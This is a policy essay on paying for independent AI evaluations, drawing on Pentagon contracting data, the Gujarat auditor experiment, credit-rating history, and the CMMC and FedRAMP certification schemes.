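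A July 2026 competition comes nearest to an anchor contract. The Defense Innovation Unit offered $100 million in prizes for uncrewed boats that can launch attack drones, and set aside another $200 million for follow-on prototypes or production. Smith (2026), in *DIU Opens $100M Challenge for Drone-Carrying Unmanned Surface Vessels*, reported that the unit planned on-water tests that autumn. Companies could see before entering that there was money for later orders, although the unit had not promised to spend it.

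Reaching production does not prove that a product is good. The Army awarded Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets it hoped soldiers would wear in combat. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that Microsoft made nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs. They will go into storage, apart from some the Army may use for testing. Under the Defense Innovation Unit's definition, a project like this would have counted as a success as soon as the Army signed the production agreement.

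### The 2025 reforms and the first results

The Trump administration responded to these complaints by ordering the Pentagon to buy faster. In a March 2025 memo, the defence secretary made other transaction agreements the default for much of the Pentagon's software, and in April the president ordered the department to prefer them more generally. In November the Pentagon published an Acquisition Transformation Strategy. According to SC Media, it puts "portfolio acquisition executives" in charge of groups of related programmes and lets them make trade-offs between those programmes. The secretary also ordered the department to abolish its old system for setting weapons requirements.

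Portfolio executives could help with the pilot problem if they could move money from a failing programme to a prototype that had just succeeded. But Congress controls the budget lines. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* explains that the Pentagon would need to restructure its budget, with lawmakers' approval, before the executives could use their full powers. Lawmakers also asked the Pentagon to compare the old and new processes, including how long each step takes. That comparison would be useful because most evidence for the reforms so far consists of announcements.

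The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which the president signed in December 2025, put parts of the reorganisation into law. An authorisation act sets policy and recommends spending levels, but the money comes from separate appropriations. A law requiring a department to buy AI evaluations would likewise do little for evaluators until the legislature also appropriated the money.

By late 2026 some purchases were moving quickly. The Army asked companies for electronic warfare equipment in April and in September signed two production contracts worth almost $196 million (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards $196M for sensors in first production contracts*). By June the Pentagon had accepted its first batch of cheap drones under another programme and shipped almost 2,000 more to the armed forces (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). The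 Defense Innovation Unit was preparing a contract to help start-ups get security clearances faster (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). Clearances are also a barrier for AI evaluators, as British police forces found when they looked for testers.

These results are for drones and sensors, which a buyer can test in the field before ordering more. They show that the Pentagon can sign contracts quickly, but it is too early to know how well the equipment will work or whether the suppliers will last.

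Results are worse for large weapons. GAO reported in June 2026 that major programmes now expect to take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything usable, and in its annual assessment it expects that average to rise. Many of these programmes began long before the reforms, so the figure cannot show that the reforms failed. But earlier attempts to speed up purchasing also left what GAO called a "status quo of slow, linear development", and the Pentagon has so far carried out almost none of the recommendations GAO made between 2022 and 2024 on developing products in stages.

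### The Pentagon's $249 million agreement for AI testing

The Pentagon has also tried to buy AI testing directly. In February 2021 its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center invited bids for testing services that any US government agency could order. *DoD Issues Potential $250M AI Evaluation Support Contract RFP* (Edwards, 2021) reported that the center expected to choose 15 to 25 suppliers. A year later the center chose 79, 44 of them small businesses. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's AI center awards contracts to 79 companies* (2022) reported that each agreement was worth up to $15 million.

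The services were close to what an anchor customer for AI assurance would want. They included building test data, writing test software, analysing models' outputs and independently verifying systems. A one-page guide from CDAO, the Pentagon's current AI office, which absorbed the older centre in 2022, says the suppliers were "vetted" for independent testing. Agencies pay no fee to use the agreement.

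But the $249 million is the most that agencies may order from all 79 suppliers together. If agencies ordered that much and divided it equally, each supplier would get about $3.2 million over five years, or $630,000 a year, enough to employ two people at the $300,000 used above. The suppliers' individual limits of $15 million add up to almost $1.2 billion, nearly five times the shared limit, so most suppliers could never reach theirs.

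Actual orders seem to have been far smaller. HigherGov's page on Scale AI's agreement, *W52P1J22A0073*, shows that 0% of the $249 million ceiling has been used and that the Pentagon extended the ordering period by a year, to January 2027. The record may be incomplete, since HigherGov compiles it from public data and GAO found serious gaps in how the Pentagon records its contracts. Orders of up to about $1 million could also be rounded down to 0%. But if agencies had bought testing on a scale anywhere close to the ceiling, some trace of it should have appeared after more than four years.

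GovCon Wire's *Scale AI Awarded $249M DOD BPA to Serve as Government-Wide AI Partner* (2022) reported the whole shared ceiling as Scale AI's award. An investor who believed the headline would have thought the company had $249 million of government business, when it had only permission to compete for orders.

A similar agreement for hiring AI experts has done slightly better. Sweetspot's *AI Talent 2.0* lists 63 companies, a spending ceiling of about $249 million and three orders worth $7.3 million in total. At least 60 of the companies have therefore received no orders.

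### Ceilings and guaranteed revenue

Announcements of government contracts often mix up three amounts. A ceiling is the most the government may order. An obligation is money the government has legally committed, usually by signing an order. A guaranteed minimum is the amount it must buy, or pay for, even if it changes its mind. A bank might lend against a guaranteed minimum or a signed order, but lending against a ceiling would be unwise.

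| Agreement | Ceiling | Money committed | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army headsets, by April 2025 | $21.9 billion originally | About $1.4 billion | 6% |
| AI experts | About $249 million | $7.3 million | 3% |
| Counter-drone equipment, September 2026 | Billions of dollars | $50 million | Under 1% |
| AI testing | $249 million | None recorded | 0% |

The counter-drone figure comes from *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026), which reported that the rest depended on Congress providing money in the new fiscal year. The figure may therefore rise quickly. The other agreements had been running for longer.

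The AI testing agreement is a blanket purchase agreement, which sets the terms for agencies' orders but obliges them to pay only for what they order. Another common type, the indefinite-delivery contract, must include a guaranteed minimum, though this can be a tiny fraction of the ceiling. Under either type, a firm won't be confident enough to hire staff unless the minimum is large. In the earlier break-even example, with a ceiling of 100 sales and no minimum, the evaluator would have expected only 12 sales, short of the 20 it needed, unless it had some other reason to expect orders.

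The agreement made testing easy to buy but did not require agencies to buy it. Agencies may have lacked money for testing, done it themselves or used other contracts. The orders do not show which, but they suggest that a shortage of approved suppliers was not the main obstacle. The Pentagon has created a more dependable market in cybersecurity by requiring many of its suppliers to get certified.

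### Buying AI models and testing them

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Officials would not say whether they had placed any orders, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, so the combined $800 million is another ceiling. They also declined to explain how they had tested the models beforehand, but said the department would assess the models' risks while trying them out.

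The Pentagon missed an opportunity to use these contracts to create demand for independent evaluators. It could have set aside part of each contract for outside tests, or made an independent evaluation a condition of using a model for sensitive work. Access to the models would still have been an obstacle. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that the government could test the models much more thoroughly if it had their weights, but Anthropic said it does not share them.

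As part of its continuing testing work for the Pentagon, Scale AI began a pilot in February 2024 to develop ways of measuring how well language models perform military tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* welcomes the project but argues that the Pentagon's present testing is too narrow and relies too much on suppliers. It recommends adding $10 million to the existing $10 million testing and research budget, mainly to build up the department's own skills.

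Scale also develops AI planning tools for military commands, and Meta, which trains its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Scale is therefore not an independent evaluator of military AI in the sense used here, even if its tests are good. An agreement open to 79 suppliers needs a rule about which of them may test which systems, because many large contractors both build AI and offer to assess it.

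The Pentagon has meanwhile reduced its own capacity to check such work. In 2025 it cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) by about half. Congress created DOT&E in the 1980s to oversee realistic tests of major weapons. The office reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary because the heads of weapons programmes want their systems to pass. It still publishes its findings, but the official who signed its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) was performing the director's duties without holding the post.

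Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that the cut signalled a wish to adopt AI faster without the usual checks. The administration could reply that a smaller office means fewer delays, and private evaluators could in principle take over some of the technical work. But a firm working for a programme depends on that programme for its next order, so it would lack the office's protection unless somebody outside the programme chose it, paid it and received its report.

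## Experiments and records on who pays the auditor

Under "auditee pays", an assessor has a reason to please the organisation it assesses. An anchor contract would make a government the client instead. The best evidence on how changing who pays can affect audits comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to commission an outside audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit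 of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private audit firm. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, into the new system and left 240 under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

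1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

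Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

| | Old rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
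| Colleges' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although some auditors were still shading their results.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at plants in the new system than at plants under the old rules. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the improvement. This finding is uncomfortable for supporters of anchor contracts, because an evaluator could do careful work for a government and still write a lenient report for a developer in the same month. A good record on public contracts would therefore not be enough reason for private buyers to trust the evaluator's commercial work.

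Plants in the new system also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by a research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The size of the effect also depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

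Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because the regulator was much more likely to take severe action against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was under one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour where plants had reason to fear the consequences. An accurate report on a dangerous AI model would likewise achieve little if no regulator or customer was prepared to act on it.

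### Four reforms in one package

The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Auditors known for leniency would have kept winning work if plants had still chosen them, no matter who paid. Without repeat readings, auditors could have pocketed the higher fee or taken a bribe.

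There are some clues about the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the checks. When the bonus started, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, although it had been falling until then. The timing of the bonus was not random, but the jump suggests that auditors had still been under-reporting after a year of central payment. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules once the colleges had checked one of their clients among those plants, so checking may help even when the auditee pays.

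A government that only paid for AI evaluations would be copying one of the four parts of the Gujarat experiment. The other three would be affordable. If the government bought 40 evaluations at $1 million each, repeating 20% of them would add $8 million. Bonuses with the same spread as in Gujarat would not raise the total cost. The most accurate half of evaluators would earn about $1.17 million per evaluation, and the least accurate quarter about $780,000.

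Checking the accuracy of AI audits would be harder. The colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, but two teams searching a model for unknown dangers may find different things even if both are careful. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract that avoids this problem, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Planting flaws in a model, as in the Jane Street contest, is a similar test.

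Random assignment also requires a pool of assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while AI evaluation has a handful of specialists, some with no close rival. An evaluator may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client is expensive.

Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and the plants pay a fixed price themselves, whereas the experiment paid auditors from a central pool. The current arrangement is close to Miles Brundage's suggestion that AI developers should "pay but not select". J-PAL's case study gives no figures on whether audits have stayed accurate. India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment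 Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

### Credit ratings before and after the switch

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, once charged investors for their ratings. Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the gap between those dates to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

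While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in the bonds' quality cannot explain the increase, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

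Bonsall (2014), however, in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same period and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Bonsall attributes this to the private information an agency gets through its contract with the issuer. Higher ratings are therefore not necessarily worse, and S&P's earlier ratings may have been too pessimistic.

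AI evaluators need private information even more than rating agencies do, so this is a serious argument for letting developers pay. But METR has obtained deep access without taking developers' money, which suggests that payment is not essential. The Gujarat experiment didn't test what happens when the auditee can withhold access, because the auditors had to visit the plant regardless of who paid them.

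*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that when investors pay for ratings, raters also lean towards the payer's position. For instance, an investor who already owns a bond may prefer a good rating. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, whose scrutiny made biased ratings harder to get away with.

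Other business from a client can matter as much as the audit fee. Arthur Andersen overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, which was also paying it millions for consulting. Duflo and colleagues cite research finding that, within one rating agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt products was more accurate than the team closer to the business side.

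### "Auditee pays" in frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors competing for contracts from developers would start "rubber stamping" the developers' work, perhaps without realising it. They think insurers and regulators are especially worth considering as payers, because both have reasons to want risk assessed accurately. They also suggest a levy on the whole industry, and note that even a small one could pay for a large expansion of auditing. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators that might receive the money.

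The paper also recommends safeguards that would be useful whoever pays the auditor. Developers and auditors should disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms, so that a developer cannot shop around for the most accommodating auditor. People who move between developers and auditors should observe a cooling-off period.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators from having other significant business with the developers they assess, or accepting any reward that depends on their findings. The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations. Its letter does not rule out a flat fee from the developer. Gujarat's old system shows the weakness of this rule, because a plant did not need to tie the fee to the result if it could choose a different auditor the following year.

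Donations can create conflicts too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that wealthy donors and staff who change employers tie many of the forum's members to the AI industry. A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticises the forum's written standard for omitting pending job offers and letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. It took nothing from the companies themselves. The donors have no formal control over its work, but many presumably own shares that could lose value after a damaging evaluation.

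The developer may also keep control of what the evaluator examines. Desai warns that customers can mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. A new payer should therefore set the scope as well as choose the evaluator.

### A pooled fund and a clearinghouse

Developers could keep paying for assessments without hiring their own assessors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that they pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million a year for a leading company. Five such companies would provide $50 million to $250 million a year, enough for 50 to 250 evaluations at $1 million each, and their contributions would rise with their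 spending.

An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly because rivals that pool their money can break competition law. The non-profit would set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them after a fixed period and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial funding.

The plan's main weakness is that it is voluntary. A company that left would save tens of millions of dollars and avoid unwelcome findings. If one company provided a third of the budget, the fund's managers would also have a reason to keep it happy. A compulsory levy would remove both problems but would need a law.

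The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create the intermediary. Its proposed clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The government would oversee the auditing firms but not do the audits. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and weakened the role of their expertise, so a purely governmental tester would be more exposed to party politics. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight would not be fully protected from that pressure, and the opt-in fee has the same weakness as the voluntary fund.

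| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Whom the assessor has most reason to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Gujarat since 2015 | The plant, at a fixed price | Software, at random | The regulator that certifies it |
| Pooled fund | Developers jointly | The fund | The fund and its largest contributors |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse and its overseers |
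| Anchor contract | The government | The government | The government |

A pooled fund could also keep evaluators from having to seek work from developers when an anchor contract ends. The government could buy evaluations through the fund and reduce its share as developers' contributions grow, while the fund continues to choose the evaluator. The government would need to secure those contributions by law or contract before it began reducing its share.

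### When the government pays

In the Gujarat experiment, the central pool held money the researchers had raised for the study and had no stake in whether a reading was high or low. A government paying for AI evaluations would rarely be as neutral. It may already use the model, write the rules for the company that built it, and decide what to do with the findings.

The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 shows how these roles can overlap. It invites developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing scheme. But Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that government purchasing could make it compulsory in practice. An agency could refuse to consider a supplier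 that had not taken part, or score participants' bids higher.

Developers want federal contracts and have seen how a dispute with the government can harm a company. Earlier in 2026, a contract dispute led the government to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology. A court had temporarily blocked both measures by June.

The order also lets one official, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), decide which models the framework covers, using a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

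A private evaluator working for such a government could face conflicting pressures. A department that had just built a system around a model might want a clean report. Officials in a dispute with the developer might welcome a damning one. Others might want nothing published, as when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The bias of auditors in Gujarat's old system was at least predictable, so readers could allow for it.

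The choice of evaluator is already political. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also attacked some evaluators, including people at METR, for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Conflicts of interest are a legitimate concern, but an administration could also cite them as a reason to drop evaluators whose findings it disliked.

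The federation's remedy is to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers' money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But they depend on the government, often on the defence department that may be buying the models. The restriction on outside work would also prevent them from taking on private customers later, so hiring them would do little to build an industry.

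### Protecting an evaluator from its public customer

Long contracts reduce the pressure on evaluators to avoid unwelcome reports. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from one department, and publishing an unwelcome report would carry a 30% chance of losing that work. The expected loss would be $3 million a year. If the department has guaranteed four years of orders, a report in the first year cannot reduce the evaluator's income until the fifth. But the pressure returns as renewal approaches, so someone outside the department should decide on renewals.

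Having several public buyers helps in a different way, by reducing what the auditor loses if one of them takes offence. If five buyers each spent $2 million a year and only one took offence, the expected loss would fall to $600,000. But five departments under the same president or prime minister may all take offence at once. American states, allied governments and the EU's AI Office would be more independent of one another. They could also share the cost of a test they all need, although sharing classified results might be difficult.

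The evaluator also needs a right to publish. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass a published set of questions, and some tests draw on classified intelligence. Tillipman suggests publishing a common method and keeping the classified threat details in a restricted annex. An evaluation contract could do the same, and let the evaluator publish its main findings after a fixed period without the department's approval. To remove anything, the department would have to persuade a reviewer who did not work for it.

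Tillipman would also have CAISI set public standards, accredited private assessors do much of the testing, and the NSA contribute its knowledge of threats without controlling the outcome. This division of work suggests that, under an anchor contract, the department using a model should not choose the model's evaluator. A separate office could choose instead, at random if more than one evaluator was qualified.

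That office could also run the accuracy bonus. It could give evaluators some models with planted flaws and others without, then reward them for finding the flaws and penalise them for false alarms. An evaluator that leaned towards the government's preferred answer would then lose money on the test models, provided it could not tell them apart from the real ones.

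## Markets for assessors that governments have already created

A government can also create customers for assessors by requiring companies to hire an assessor of their choice. This "auditee pays" model has the bias that the Gujarat experiment exposed, but it can bring in far more money than governments now spend on AI evaluation. The US government has tried it twice in cybersecurity, for defence contractors and for cloud services.

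### The Pentagon's certification programme

Since 2017, defence contractors that handle "controlled unclassified information" (sensitive data that is not secret) have had to follow federal cybersecurity standards. For years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 review in which inspectors found that all ten research contractors they examined were breaking the rules.

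The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check its contractors' cybersecurity, and simplified it in 2024 after complaints about its cost and complexity. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels. Companies at Level 1 check themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and a company whose sensitive data relates to defence must hire an accredited assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, and the government does the assessment.

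The Pentagon planned to introduce the scheme gradually, partly to give assessors time to expand:

| Phase | Planned start | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| I | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessments as a condition of winning contracts |
| II | 10 November 2026 | Accredited assessors for many Level 2 contractors |
| III | November 2027 | Government assessments at Level 3 |
| IV | November 2028 | The rules apply to all covered contracts |

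Phase I went ahead. On 13 July 2026, four months before Phase II, the Pentagon suspended everything after it.

The Pentagon's CMMC scheme has produced an industry of sorts. The Pentagon gave a private body, The Cyber AB, a contract at no cost to the government to authorise assessment firms. By December 2025 it had authorised 92 firms, and the scheme had 633 certified individual assessors. The number of firms had risen to 103 by May 2026, according to *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026).

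ExecutiveGov estimated that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, and the Pentagon estimated that a small company would pay its assessor roughly $31,000. If all 80,000 paid that once every three years, assessors would earn about $830 million a year. By contrast, the Pentagon's agreement for AI testing has no recorded orders.

The government would still have paid some of the cost of assessments indirectly. Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) reported a Pentagon official's warning that contractors would "pass it on to the government" and that programmes would cost more. A mandate spreads the cost across the price of everything the Pentagon buys, so no official has to defend a budget for assessments, but the government's spending on them is also harder to measure.

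### Too few assessors, or too few customers?

With 80,000 companies on a three-year cycle, each of the 103 firms would have had to complete about 260 assessments a year, or five a week. Experts told Host that the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors and that companies already faced long waits. GAO found in March 2026 that the department had no plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could waive the requirement when necessary, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme.

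However, many contractors may not have been ready either. Payam Pourkhomami, the head of OSIbeyond, told Host that only about 1% of the companies that needed Level 2 certification had it, and George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) describes contractors' readiness and assessors' capacity as uneven. The Pentagon had already revised the scheme once, so contractors had reason to wait to see whether the deadline would hold, and assessment firms had little reason to hire for a rush that might never come.

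The suspension justified their caution. Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a law firm's summary, says officials were told to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts as well as new tenders. The assessment firms had trained staff and passed a government check of their own security, but they had no Pentagon orders to be compensated for. An anchor contract with a termination payment would have protected them better. EU lawmakers did something similar to AI assessors when they postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

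Some of the demand for CMMC assessments may survive the Phase 2 pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Redspin, which ran the survey, is an assessment firm, and companies interested in certification were probably more likely to answer.

Companies can also be sued for falsely certifying their own security. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, by Hive Systems, which sells compliance services, mentions recent settlements of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation. An outside check can reduce that risk. A law that made AI developers liable for false safety claims could give them a similar reason to hire evaluators, even without a mandate.

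### What certification cost small firms

The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Pentagon's announcement under its new name, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies away. The figures behind this complaint measure different things:

| Estimate for a small company | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fee paid to the assessor | About $31,000 |
| Whole assessment, including the company's own preparation | About $102,000 |
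| Everything, including fixing weak security | Up to $594,000 |

The first two estimates are the Pentagon's, and the third is from the federal Small Business Administration (SBA). The assessor's fee is only about 5% of the SBA's total, and much of the rest pays for security that these contractors should have had since 2017. Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) mistakenly gave $600,000 as the SBA's estimate for a third-party assessment alone.

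Contractors' comments also support this. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarises an investigation by Federal News Network, which obtained the Pentagon's internal summaries of 997 responses to its request for comments. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which data they had to protect, and some objected to assessors' fees. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said more than half of respondents supported the pause. Their support is unsurprising, since many of them would otherwise have had to pay.

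Certification still burdened small firms. Large contractors demanded Level 2 certification from small suppliers that did not need it, in case they later had to share sensitive data with them. A company seeking its first defence contract also had to pay for certification before it could compete, while established suppliers could spread the cost over existing work. CSIS suggests loans or grants to cover the upfront cost.

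An AI mandate could have the same problem. If an evaluation found that a model needed three months of safety work, its developer might count the cost of the delay as part of the cost of the evaluation. This would burden small developers most, so a mandate needs a size threshold, like the one in the Illinois law. Publishing assessors' fees separately from the cost of fixing what they find would also help.

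### How good were the checks?

The Pentagon's inspector general audited how the department authorised cybersecurity assessment firms. According to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026), the audit found that the department had not properly checked whether firms met all the requirements before authorising them. One recommendation in DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) was to verify that the certified assessors of every firm already authorised actually worked there. An accreditation scheme for AI evaluators would also need to check such basic facts, even though judging evaluators' technical skill is harder.

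CMMC also still uses the 2020 version of its standard, although the US standards agency published a new one in May 2024. The accreditation body told GAO that updating the training and exams after a rule change could take up to a year. A year is slow for cybersecurity and would be far too slow for AI, where developers may release several models in that time.

Davies criticised the scheme for checking security at a single moment even though threats change constantly, and told a conference that "Compliance doesn't equal security". She also complained that it ignored the machinery in contractors' factories, which hackers can attack too. These are good arguments for better checks, but the Pentagon now has self-assessment, with government inspections of selected companies. In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors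 doubted their own scores, which had reached a record high.

Contractors choose their assessors. It is hard to say how lenient those assessors are, because nobody seems to have published repeat checks like the ones in Gujarat. The Pentagon could have mandated assessments and still assigned the assessors itself, with contractors paying a fixed fee, as Gujarat's regulator now does.

The scheme may return. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. They include clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security schemes, and possibly a narrower version of Phase II, though Hive Systems stresses that none of this is approved policy.

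### FedRAMP

Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has required cloud services that handle federal agencies' data to pass a security review. The cloud company normally hires one of roughly 40 accredited assessors and pays for a new assessment every year, so the assessors get steady business. The rules bar an assessor from judging a system it helped the company prepare, but the company still chooses its assessor.

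Under FedRAMP, agencies can reuse one another's reviews instead of testing the same service repeatedly. Reuse would suit AI well because many departments use the same few models, but it also limits the assessors' income. By the end of 2024, FedRAMP had authorised only about 350 services, fewer than ten for each assessor.

The government did not always enforce the requirement. GAO reported in 2019 that 15 of 24 large agencies had used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised, including one agency that used 90 of them. Each such purchase gave cloud companies less reason to pay for an assessment. GAO also examined a few agencies' security paperwork and found gaps, which suggests that reviewers did not always catch poor work.

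In 2024, GAO found that estimates of the cost of authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, and that agencies did not track their own costs consistently. A company usually also needed an agency to sponsor its application, which was a serious obstacle for start-ups because agencies were reluctant to spend time on a service they could not yet use. More assessors would not have fixed this, because the shortage was of government sponsors and reviewers.

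The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. It replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks that can run continuously, and the first pilot let companies apply without a sponsor. Assessors in the pilot had to judge whether the automated evidence was reliable. FedRAMP also speeded up its older process, and by July 2025 it had authorised 114 services that fiscal year, more than twice the total for the previous year.

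Automation works for questions such as whether a company encrypts its data, because a computer can check the settings. Standard tests of AI models can be automated in much the same way. But if a mandate accepted only automated evidence, evaluators would be paid for the work that is easiest to measure and would have little reason to keep the experts who search for unexpected behaviour.

### Licensed verifiers for AI

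Several proposals would create a similar market for AI. The best known is for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes a voluntary version in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. A state chooses the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk. The licensed organisations write technical criteria for those outcomes and test the systems of companies that apply. A company that passes gets a seal of approval, and the state could also give it some protection from lawsuits. A model can lose this certification if it stops meeting the criteria, and a verification organisation can lose its licence if it stops being independent.

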